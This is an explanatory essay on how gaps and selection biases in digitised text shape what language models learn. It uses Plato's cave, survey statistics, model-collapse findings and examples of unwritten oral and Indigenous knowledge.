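# Training-data coverage and the Plato's cave problem: how digitised text and media skew what AI models learn

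## The Plato's cave argument about training data

The Plato's cave argument about training data is the claim that AI models learn a distorted picture of the world because their training data is a distorted record of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from digitised text, and related models learn from images, audio and video. Most of what people know, say and make never enters the training data, and what does comes disproportionately from a few regions and languages. Writers in computing, media studies and rhetoric have made versions of the argument since at least 2024, often using Plato's allegory of the cave.

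### The allegory and how a model learns

In the *Republic*, Plato imagines people who have been chained in a cave since childhood and can see only the wall in front of them. A fire burns behind them. Other people walk along a road between the fire and the prisoners, holding carved figures of humans and animals above a low wall. The prisoners see the carvings' shadows and hear the carriers' voices echo off the rock. Because they have never known anything else, they take the shadows for real things and the echoes for the shadows' speech. A freed prisoner finds the firelight painful, climbs out of the cave, and only slowly becomes able to see the things outside and finally the sun.

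Plato's prisoners give prizes to whoever best remembers which shadows tend to come before, after or together with others, and so best guesses what will come next. Training a language model selects for much the same skill. A developer first assembles a *training corpus*, the collection of text or media from which the model learns. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists web crawls, books and articles as the usual sources. Software then cuts the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable.

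The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty over a corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The formula does not refer to the world that the corpus describes.

*Post-training* is later training, on examples, ratings or rewards, that shapes how the model answers. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it usually starts with the same next-token objective, applied to instructions paired with good responses. People then rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses that network's scores to train the language model to give answers that people prefer. Post-training therefore adds a second body of data, which has its own gaps. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limits of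 the 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues that established the method: the people who supplied the examples and rankings were not representative, and the data was almost entirely English.

*Coverage* is the degree to which a corpus contains material from or about each part of the world and of human activity. A corpus can contain a lot of material about a place but little from it. For example, it might hold thousands of pages about village life in southern India, nearly all of them by visitors writing in English.

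### Three uses of the cave

People use Plato's cave to make at least three different claims about AI. The main one discussed here is the coverage claim, that the shadows on the wall are an incomplete and lopsided selection. In *Plato's Shadows in the Digital Cave* (2024), the prisoner is the model and the shadows are data from cultures that have "the means and inclination to digitize" what they know. The paper proposes counting the languages, regions and types of content in training data, and says such a count "would likely reveal this imbalance".

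Aeon's *Holes in the web* (2025), by Dennison, who studies the design of responsible AI at Cornell University, reports that about 7.5 percent of the world's people speak Hindi, but only 0.2 percent of the text in Common Crawl is in Hindi. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages from which developers build many corpora. The essay also describes Indian builders and water managers whose methods are passed on by word of mouth. It opens with Dennison's father, who had a tumour on his tongue. After days of reading online, Dennison sided with the doctors who wanted to operate, but the father secretly took a traditional herbal preparation instead, and the tumour went away. Dennison finds it hard to believe that the herbs did it, and one recovery could not show that they did. The story illustrates why the coverage argument must separate whether a claim is online from whether it is true. A claim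 missing from the web may be false, but a search that finds only one side of a question does not disprove the other.

*AI Knows Everything* (Sharma, 2026), a chapter for writing teachers, divides the missing material into three kinds. Some is written down but out of the models' reach, in academic databases, government records and most books. Some is in the thousands of languages that the models barely use. The largest part, in Sharma's view, was never text, because people carry it in crafts, rituals, relationships and oral traditions. The claim about books and databases is the least certain of the three, since leading developers do not publish full lists of their training data. In Sharma's version of the cave, the prisoner is the user, who sits before a screen of confident answers and mistakes them for knowledge of everything.

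The coverage claim fits Plato's cave only loosely. The claim is about sampling, and its obvious remedy is to collect more text from more places. Plato's prisoners have plenty of shadows, but they mistake them for real things. Showing them the shadows of a wider range of carvings would not correct that mistake.

A second group of writers stays closer to Plato, arguing that text records what people have thought about the world, so a model that learns from text learns about the world only indirectly. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) describes training as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains" that yields a crude copy of human thinking without the means by which people came to think that way. He offers this as an alternative to the inference that the mind may learn by a simple algorithm because language models gain mind-like abilities from one. He also uses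 it to explain why models that learned to predict video had not, by mid-2025, matched the results of next-token prediction on text. Video shows the physical world but does not contain people's conclusions about it. This explanation is plausible, but video is also far bulkier and takes more compute to train on, which could explain some of the lag.

Others have made the point about mediation more vividly. *The cave allegory revisited*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes GPT as a blind oracle in a deeper cave, who hears only the prisoners' talk and tries to predict the next syllable. *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* compares learning from text alone to studying a leaflet in Korean without knowing what any word means. It also lists inputs that even models trained on images lack, including touch, temperature, smell, pain and the sense of one's own body. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or,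 Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) takes up the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of language models as "cultural technologies", a means of passing human ideas along.

Mediation, a model's reliance on human descriptions of the world, is a separate problem from coverage, which is how much of the world the data includes. A library of everything ever written would cover all writing, but a model trained on it would still learn about the world only through what people wrote. Cameras would reduce that reliance, but coverage would still be poor if they were all in the same ten cities. The two problems are related because people choose what to describe, so even the data on a well-covered place may overrepresent some aspects of it and underrepresent others.

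The third claim, about convergence, is the main challenge to the coverage argument. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) accept that training data are shadows, but conjecture that as models grow, they better represent the world that casts those shadows. If so, a lopsided record might matter much less than it seems. But the data must be a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements", and proponents of the coverage argument dispute that they are diverse enough.

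### The argument in steps

Without the cave, the coverage argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of what people know, say and make never enters a digital record.
2. The digital record, and the part of it that developers collect, draws unevenly on the world's regions, languages and activities.
3. A model fits the corpus that its developers give it.
4. So the model's picture of the world leans towards whatever the corpus over-represents.

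Few people would deny that the record is incomplete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses set notation to show that the facts in the training data are a subset of all the facts about the world, and that the larger set keeps growing while each corpus is a finite snapshot. The record also loses material through expired links, lapsed domains, obsolete file formats and removed pages, as *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) notes. To find out how much is missing, researchers can compare what archives hold with what they have scanned, count the languages that have little or no written literature, and ask practitioners how much of their skill has been written down.

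An incomplete corpus gives a skewed picture only if the missing part differs from the part that got in. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen people, for example, can describe a country of a hundred million quite well. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise that coverage is uneven. Researchers can test that premise by counting what a corpus contains and comparing the count with an outside measure. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) compares Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training data for language models, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence.

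It is difficult to choose an outside measure to compare a corpus against. The usual choice is the number of speakers of each language, which is reasonable for judging whose voices a corpus contains but a poor guide to whether it contains enough chemistry. Even a corpus that matched the world's speakers language by language could consist mainly of text by young, well-educated speakers of each language. A corpus probably has no single correct set of proportions, but some suit a given use better than others.

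The best evidence for the premise that models fit their corpora would come from experiments that train the same model on two corpora differing in one known respect, then check whether the outputs differ in that respect too. Correlations are easier to get. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that models seldom make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. This correlation does not show how much of the effect comes from pretraining, since famous facts probably appear more often in post-training as well.

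Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that nothing allows the model to correct for the unevenness. A pollster who knows that a sample contains too many graduates can give each graduate less weight. A corpus may similarly contain information about its own gaps, in census tables, ethnographies, and articles about which languages are underrepresented online. A model may also be able to use in Javanese what it learned from English, and developers can add material in post-training or connect the model to a search engine. Researchers can directly test how well these corrections work by comparing a model's answers about each place with national statistics, opinion surveys and the judgement of local experts, and checking whether the mistakes are worst where coverage is thinnest.

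### What a skewed picture could consist of

"Skewed" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The mildest is ignorance. If the corpus contains nothing about a village's irrigation rules, the model has no information about them. If it gave no answer, a user would at least know to look elsewhere.

Often the model answers even when it doesn't know, and gets the answer wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this has a statistical cause. Their result concerns "arbitrary" facts, which nobody could work out from the training data. A calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must produce falsehoods about such facts at a certain minimum rate, even if every sentence in its corpus is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* ties the problem to the *singleton rate*, the share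 of facts in the training data that appear there exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such falsehoods about facts that tend to appear more than once. Facts about thinly covered places seem likely to appear once or not at all, and if so, those places should get a disproportionate share of invented answers. Misinformation in the corpus can also cause errors, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that it can dominate what the model learns if enough pages repeat it.

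Wrong proportions are harder to notice, because each answer may be acceptable on its own. Dennison invents a corpus in which 60 percent of the statements about favourite foods name pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biriyani. A model asked the question a hundred times might say pizza well over 60 times and biriyani hardly ever. The corpus misrepresents the world's tastes, and the answers then misrepresent the corpus. Dennison attributes the second distortion to training models to predict the most probable token. That seems not quite right, since the pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the corpus at exactly 60, 30 and 10 percent. The extra pizza answers more plausibly come from text-generation settings that favour likely tokens, and from post-training.

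Finally, a model may present one group's view as everyone's. Sharma asked ChatGPT how to organise a discussion of climate justice by the method of the *Nyayasutra*, a classical South Asian text on reasoning. The answer began with a plausible definition, then advised participants to "state their thesis at the outset", which Sharma regards as Aristotle's rhetoric mislabelled as South Asian. On Sharma's account, Nyaya deliberation is a joint search for truth that opens with something more like a hypothesis, so the answer was wrong about Nyaya and also treated a Greek model of argument as the general one. The example is less clear-cut than that, because translators commonly render the first step of a Nyaya inference as "thesis", and the text itself distinguishes several kinds of debate. One prompt also cannot show how often such errors happen. OpenAI does concede, in guidance for educators that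 Sharma quotes, that ChatGPT "is skewed towards Western views".

These faults need different measurements and repairs. Checking answers against an encyclopedia catches errors but misses wrong proportions. Training a model to admit when it does not know replaces some errors with admissions of ignorance, but it does not fix an answer that accurately describes weddings in Ohio when the question was about weddings in general.

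## How selective data produces a skewed model

A statement has to get through several stages before a model can learn from it. Someone must write it down or record it, and someone must digitise the record if it did not start out digital. The digital copy must sit where software can reach it, which rules out most pages behind a login or a paywall. A crawler, the program that downloads pages for an archive, must visit it. Finally, the copy must survive the filters that developers use to remove spam, duplicates and text that looks poor in quality. The *inclusion probability* of a statement, the chance that it ends up in the corpus, is the product of its chances at each stage:

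inclusion probability = P(recorded) × P(digitised) × P(accessible) × P(crawled) × P(kept by filters)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier stages, so P(crawled) is the chance that a crawler visits a page that is already online and open. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, break down survey responses in the same way, into being invited to take part and then answering. For web text, the crawling stage depends heavily on one organisation, Common Crawl. It supplies 85.3 percent of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*.

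Modest differences at each stage multiply into a large one. The table below uses invented percentages for two regions.

| Stage | Region A | Region B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | 50% | 25% |
| Digitised | 60% | 25% |
| Accessible | 50% | 20% |
| Crawled | 67% | 40% |
| Kept by filters | 40% | 20% |
| **Inclusion probability** | **4%** | **0.1%** |

No stage favours A by more than 2.5 to 1, but because the ratios multiply, a statement from A is 40 times as likely to reach the corpus as one from B. Even if B digitised 60 percent of its records, as A does, a statement from A would still be about 17 times as likely to reach it. If none of B's statements made it through one of the stages, none would reach the corpus, whatever the rates at the other stages.

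The formula counts a statement as either included in the training data or not. But websites copy one another, and developers sometimes repeat sources they value, so a popular text can appear hundreds of times. For such texts, the expected number of copies matters more than the chance of being included at all.

### What training fits

The average penalty in pretraining, called *cross-entropy*, shows why a model inherits these differences. Take some passage, and let p(x) be the share of times that the corpus continues it with x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. Then the average penalty is

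L = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the corpus is, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest when they match.

The world enters the formula only through p. If w(x) is how often x occurs in the world and π(x) is its inclusion probability, then

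p(x) = w(x)π(x) / Σ w(y)π(y)

If everything has the same probability π of entering the corpus, π cancels and the corpus matches the world, even if it contains only a small part of it. But if π varies, the corpus is distorted, and a model that perfectly minimises its training penalty will reproduce that distortion exactly. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) expresses this as the difference between P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X that we want the model to learn, and P(Y|X,S), the probability it learns from selected data, where S stands for selection into the dataset.

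### Two regions and one opinion

Suppose region A has 20 percent of the world's people and region B has 80 percent. In A, 30 percent of people hold a view, and in B 70 percent do. The true rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 62 percent. Each person makes one statement for or against the view, and the statements reach the corpus at the rates in the table.

Out of a million people, the corpus gets 8,000 statements from A and 800 from B. Of these, 2,400 and 560 favour the view, which is 2,960 out of 8,800, or about 34 percent. The majority view is now a minority view in the corpus, even though every statement was sincere and accurately quoted. Training would pull a model away from the right answer of 62 percent, because the average penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 0.80 for predicting 62 percent and about 0.64 for predicting 34 percent.

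The way software generates text can widen the gap. It usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, often after adjusting them with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives

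0.336² / (0.336² + 0.664²) ≈ 0.20

So a view that 62 percent of people hold appears in one answer out of five. This arithmetic is exact only when a single token settles the answer, because temperature applies to each token separately. With a representative corpus, the same setting would have produced the view in 73 percent of answers, exaggerating a real majority instead of one that the selection created. Raising the temperature above 1 would not restore the real majority, since it moves 34 percent towards 50 but never past it.

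### Weighting the data back

A standard correction for unequal inclusion is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Meng (2018) discusses in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. It weights each record by one divided by its probability of inclusion. A statement from A then counts for 1/0.04 = 25 people and a statement from B for 1/0.001 = 1,000. The supporters add up to 2,400 × 25 + 560 × 1,000 = 620,000 out of a million, which restores the 62 percent. A developer could do the same in training by multiplying the penalty on each document by its weight, or by training on each of B's texts 40 times as often as each of A's.

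Weighting works only if somebody knows the inclusion probabilities. Meng points out that for large datasets that nobody designed as samples, analysts almost never know them even approximately, and that small errors in small probabilities can produce enormous weights. In the two-region example, if the developer's estimate for B is wrong by a factor of two, the weighted answer is 57 or 66 percent, still far better than 34. But if the corpus held five statements from B instead of 800, each would have to represent 160,000 people.

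Even with exact rates for each region, weighting cannot correct for people whose inclusion probability is zero. Suppose that 200,000 of B's 800,000 people speak a language that nobody writes, and that the view is held by only 10 percent of them but 90 percent of the rest of B. The corpus has nothing from these 200,000 people to weight. The weighted estimate is therefore 75 percent, which is correct for everyone else but too high for the population as a whole.

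Weighting also fails when the people in the corpus differ from their neighbours outside it. Suppose B's 800 statements come mostly from graduates in cities, 40 percent of whom hold the view. Counting each statement a thousand times gives a worldwide estimate of 38 percent. Within B, a person's chance of inclusion now depends on their opinion, and nobody could work out the right individual weights without already knowing how common the opinion is.

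Yang and colleagues examined a 2021 COVID-19 survey of Facebook users in India, where only 40 percent of adults used the site actively, so most adults had no chance of taking part. Weighting the responses by age and gender lowered the share of men from 84 to 66 percent, still above the 52 percent in the population. The weights did not adjust for education, and people with a college education made up 74 percent of respondents before and after weighting, compared with 13 percent of Indian adults. Over four months, the weighted survey estimated an average first-dose vaccination rate of 71 percent, while government records showed 35 percent.

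### Why more data does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that trillions of tokens must average out such problems. Meng's identity shows why they need not. Let f be the fraction of the population in the data, σ the standard deviation of some trait across the population, and ρ the correlation between having the trait and being in the data. Then

average in the data − true average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

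The error equals the covariance between inclusion and the trait, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of inclusion and the trait. Inclusion is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a fraction f, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Dividing this by f gives the middle term, √((1−f)/f). Because the result is algebraic, it holds for any method of collection, provided that the values in the data are true.

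Random sampling keeps ρ extremely small, on the order of 1/√N for a population of N. Other methods offer no such guarantee. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, told pollsters whom they supported, and that 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters did so compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. The correlation is then only about −0.005, a size that Meng also found in a large online election survey. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n, so the random sample that would do equally well has size

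n ≈ f / ((1−f)ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

The formula does not include population size, so a sample of one percent of a country ten times as large, with the same correlation, would also be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when a realistic margin would be about 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets can make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

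In the two-region example, the correlation is about −0.055, and the 8,800 statements give an estimate of the world's average opinion that is only as accurate as one from three people chosen at random. Collecting ten times as many statements at the same 40-to-1 ratio would leave the corpus rate at 34 percent. A larger corpus would start to help only once the collectors had run out of people in A. Yang and colleagues found a real case almost as extreme in the Indian Facebook survey, which drew about 25,000 responses a week. In the median week, the estimate from those responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of two people.

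### Where the comparison with surveys fails

A language model predicts what comes next in a particular context, so it does not need the single average over everybody that a pollster usually wants. If a prompt makes clear that the speaker lives in B, the relevant frequencies are those in B's statements, where 560 out of 800, or 70 percent, favour the view. That is the correct figure, and A's 8,000 statements do not affect it. In the notation above, P(Y|X,S) equals P(Y|X) when selection depends only on X. Over-representation therefore does most of its harm when a prompt gives no sign of which region it concerns and the model falls back on the mixture in its corpus. A prompt's language, spelling and place names can all supply such signs.

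Context does not always correct the skew. If B's statements come from unusual people, the model will answer a prompt about B with those people's opinions. If B has no statements, the model can only infer B's opinions from other text. B's statements also make up only one eleventh of the corpus, so they contribute about one eleventh of the total penalty. If a model were too small to fit everything, fitting B badly would raise that total only slightly.

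The comparison is also weak for questions that are not about averages. A model may learn more about the boiling point of ethanol from one good chemistry book than from a million forum posts, even if their writers are a representative sample.

A skewed survey can still measure some comparisons well. When Yang and colleagues used the Indian data to estimate the weekly change in vaccination instead of the level, the effective sample size rose from two people to about 1,900, because the bias was similar each week and mostly cancelled out. By the same reasoning, a model could be badly wrong about how common a practice is and still be right that it is spreading, although the vaccination study did not test language models.

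### When outputs become data

In its favourite-food example, Dennison's essay in Aeon calls the model's surplus of pizza answers *mode amplification*. A temperature of 0.5 would be enough to raise pizza from 60 percent of answers in the corpus to about 78 percent of the model's answers, and to reduce biriyani from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Amplification also occurs in deep learning more generally. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of models for studying the effects of training, describes it as one of the best established findings about social bias in deep learning systems.

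Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, repeatedly asked two models for lists of twenty languages. Italian came up 508 times and a sign language once, though Italian and sign languages each have roughly 70 million users. The comparison is a little unfair because the signers are divided among many languages. It also cannot show how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much the models added, because Peterson did not count how often the data mentions Italian or sign languages.

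Amplified answers can then become training data. Suppose that in the two-region example each new corpus consists entirely of the previous model's answers at temperature 0.5. The share favouring the view falls from 34 percent to 20, then to 6, and then to less than half a percent. If half of every new corpus instead comes from people, at the original 34 percent, the decline stops with the share at about 20 percent in the corpus and about 6 percent in the model's answers. The outcome depends on how much of the text on the web comes from models and how much of that text developers filter out.

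*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare material can disappear even without amplification. If a statement has a probability below one in a million, a sample of a million statements will contain fewer than one copy on average. A model trained only on a sample with no copies cannot recover the statement. This can happen in every generation, so the rarest material tends to disappear first. The researchers also trained successive versions of a small language model on text from the version before. Performance fell when they discarded the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of it. Total collapse is therefore unlikely for developers who keep their old corpora, but keeping them does little for groups that those corpora barely covered.

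A model's output can feed back into its answers without retraining, because many systems search for documents and give them to the model before it answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which answers collapse when the model wrote the retrieved documents itself. The same could happen when people write the documents. Someone writing about the best films ever made might ask ChatGPT for a list and then write every sentence themselves. A detector of AI text would pass the article, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

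Peterson is mainly concerned with human knowledge, and he uses the term *knowledge collapse* for a progressive narrowing of the information that is available to people and that they think worth seeking. He simulated 25 people and represented the full range of knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that always falls within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the last 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one, and they gradually learn from earlier rounds which source earns them more. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes the public curve it inherits for all there is to know, much as Plato's prisoners take shadows for reality.

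Peterson measured how far public knowledge ended up from the truth using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The distance was 0.09 with AI samples at full price, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount. Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09. Learning faster which source was worth more offset part of the damage.

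These results depend heavily on two assumptions, the cut-off point and the arrival of new generations. A cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40 percent of the curve. When Peterson moved it to two standard deviations, which removes only about the rarest 5 percent, the effect was minimal. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the loss did not keep growing, so there was no collapse in his sense. The simulation also leaves out follow-up questions, though a real user can ask a chatbot for an obscure or dissenting view. The assumption that people will choose the source that is easier to use has better support. Aeon cites a study in which Google users in the United States were less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appeared beside them.

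A later model reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that people who study their own problems also add a little to shared general knowledge. AI advice makes that study less worthwhile, so general knowledge can shrink, and in some conditions disappear, even if all the advice is good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. It also objects to their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself, which has become hard to defend.

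## Human knowledge that was never written down or digitised

Most everyday talk leaves no record, and the same is true of much oral knowledge and practical skill. Archives hold billions of pages that nobody has scanned. The sheer amount of this missing material is a poor guide to how much a model fails to learn.

### Everyday speech

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and historian Ada Palmer argue in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (2026) that language models learn from a narrow part of human language. The models train on books, websites, social media posts, and film and television dialogue, but on very little of the unscripted conversation that makes up most speech. Screen dialogue is a poor substitute because it is scripted and overrepresents certain situations. They write that police dramas alone fill a quarter of prime-time television.

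Schneier and Palmer expect this gap to distort a model's picture of how people treat each other. People are nastier online than face to face, and a forum quarrel can stay online for years while the conversation in which the two people make up goes unrecorded. They compare this to the case of Cicero, who wrote 10 percent of all surviving Latin but whose works contain 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". By those figures, he used the word about 21 times as often per page as the other surviving authors. A reader who treated the surviving texts as a fair sample of Roman opinion would greatly overestimate how much other Romans cared about the republic.

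Schneier and Palmer's evidence from the models themselves is weaker. When told "I hate Beth!", ChatGPT affirms the feeling, offers to listen and asks what is going on, in a longer reply than a friend would give. They attribute this to training on writing, but post-training could explain it equally well if the people who ranked the answers preferred long, sympathetic ones.

Psychologists have measured how much people talk by having them carry a recorder that switches on at intervals. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 such studies covering 2,197 people aged 10 to 94. The device typically recorded 30 seconds of sound about every 12 minutes during waking hours, and researchers estimated daily word counts from transcripts of the speech. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349, but individuals ranged from fewer than 100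 to more than 120,000. *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), an interview with Matthias Mehl, one of the psychologists who led the work, gives the overall average as about 12,700.

Eight billion people speaking 12,700 words each would produce about 100 trillion words a day. At the rough rate of 1.25 tokens per word used in *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), that would be about 127 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a large public dataset of English web pages, as holding 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. On these figures, the world speaks that many tokens in less than three hours. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), or about three and a half hours of speech.

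The estimate is rough. The participants lived in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia, and Mehl warns against extending findings from such countries to the whole world. Daily word counts also fell by about 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, so today's average may be lower. The estimate covers every language, while FineWeb is in English. According to Aeon, about a fifth of the world's people speak English. That would make English speech at most 25 trillion tokens a day, and probably much less, since many of those people mostly speak another language. But even if the worldwide estimate were three times too high, people would still speak more tokens in a day than FineWeb contains.

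The volume of speech nevertheless overstates the loss. FineWeb is deduplicated, whereas the speech estimate counts every repetition. People greet each other, ask for a bag, tell children to put their shoes on, and tell the same story to three friends. A model that had seen ten thousand such exchanges would probably learn little from ten billion more. Other remarks, such as "no, the other one", mean nothing to anyone who cannot see what the speaker is pointing at. People also spend a lot of time talking about things they have read or watched, which a corpus may already contain.

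The more serious loss concerns proportions, such as how often people talk about politics, how they disagree and make up, and how they speak in dialects they seldom write. Recordings can correct mistaken impressions of these. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, for example, found little moral language in the recorded conversations of 542 people in the United States. Measuring proportions takes far fewer than 127 trillion tokens. By Meng's arithmetic, recordings of a few hundred randomly chosen people could be enough.

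Recording private talk, however, invades people's privacy. Tidwell and colleagues had 631,030 recordings but published only the data derived from them, because the audio and transcripts would have exposed the participants. Schneier and Palmer know of at least one startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, and they expect anything larger to raise massive privacy concerns. Some corpora do include speech. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of about two trillion tokens, includes transcripts of two million YouTube videos. But people who upload videos know that strangers may hear them, so even unscripted videos are not a sample of private talk.

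### Oral and local knowledge

Most of the world's nearly 7,400 languages have no written record, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* notes that the speakers of about 3,500 of these languages together make up as little as 0.1 percent of the world's people. That is some eight million people, or an average of roughly 2,300 speakers per language. Communities of that size pass on much of what they know by talking and showing.

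In a widely cited 2021 study of such knowledge, Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte of the University of Zurich analysed 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75 percent of the uses were associated with only one language. Threatened languages accounted for over 86 percent of these single-language uses in North America and Amazonia and 31 percent in New Guinea. Fewer than 5 percent of the plant species were threatened, so in many places the knowledge is likely to disappear before the plants do.

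Dennison's essay in Aeon uses this result to illustrate the knowledge that AI lacks. But a use that people know in only one language may still be in print, and in English. *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries*, in Popular Science, describes the 12,495 uses as "documented". In a later study, *The forest of knowledge under global change*, Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026) collected 90,536 reports of plant uses in the Amazon basin from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. They linked 74 percent of the uses to only one culture each, but all of the uses came from publications, and the researchers have put a dataset of more than 76,000 reports online.

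A model could therefore have learned about many of these uses from text. Whether it did depends on how many of the 700 works are online and open to crawlers. Even then, a use that appears in a single article may be one of the singletons that models tend to get wrong.

The 74 percent may also partly reflect where botanists and anthropologists have worked. Five cultures supplied 47 percent of the reports, and Ecuador had almost twice as many as Brazil. If researchers study one group but never visit its neighbours, a remedy the neighbours also use will look unique to that group. Reports of medicinal uses outnumber reports of food uses by nearly three to one, which Cámara-Leret and colleagues regard as a bias in the research. These counts don't measure whether the remedies work.

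According to the same paper, about half of the Amazon's 400 or so Indigenous groups do not appear in the literature at all, which is better evidence for the coverage argument. Nobody can say how much unique plant knowledge these groups have, but a corpus containing all 700 works would still have nothing from them.

Writing knowledge down in another language can also lose part of it. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* tested students on local birds and traditional uses of plants, and found that their scores correlated closely with their skill in their Indigenous language. Most Indigenous plant and animal names there have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's main common language, and no matching scientific name. Without a name the reader recognises, a note that a certain bark treats fever is of little use, because the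 reader cannot tell which tree it comes from.

Conversely, a gap in a model's answers does not prove a gap in the record. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, describes asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous methods, though mainstream environmental research covers them extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington asked why, the models supplied the missing material, so they had evidently learned it. One question on one subject cannot show how often this happens, but adding more text about Indigenous forestry to the corpus might not have changed those answers much.

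### Skill that is hard to put into words

Some knowledge disappears before the words for it do. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, a study of plant names among a linguistic minority in southern Italy, suggests that people first stopped gathering the plants, then forgot the details of how to use them, and remembered the names longest. Nearly everyone who still gave the names was over sixty. A dictionary compiled late in this process can list many plants that nobody knows how to use.

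Other skills would be hard to record even from an expert in mid-career, because they depend on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called *tacit knowledge*, which people have but cannot fully explain. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but the instruction to knead "until smooth and elastic" mainly helps people who already know how that feels.

Two of Dennison's Indian examples show how unwritten knowledge and tacit skill overlap. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives natural building techniques, wanted to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before Ashok could learn it. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of connected lakes for centuries. They controlled water flow, cleared silt from the tanks, and advised farmers which crops to grow, depending on the rains. The city later turned to distant dams and boreholes,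 and many Neeruganti found other work. People restoring the lakes now ask the community's elders for advice, because nobody wrote the methods down.

Much unwritten knowledge could probably have gone into a manual, such as a recipe for bricks or a list of crops that suit a dry year. It went unrecorded because nobody with the time and money wrote it down. A manual would have more trouble conveying how a good lime mixture feels in the hand. Video could show a brickmaker's movements, but not the weight or wetness of the material.

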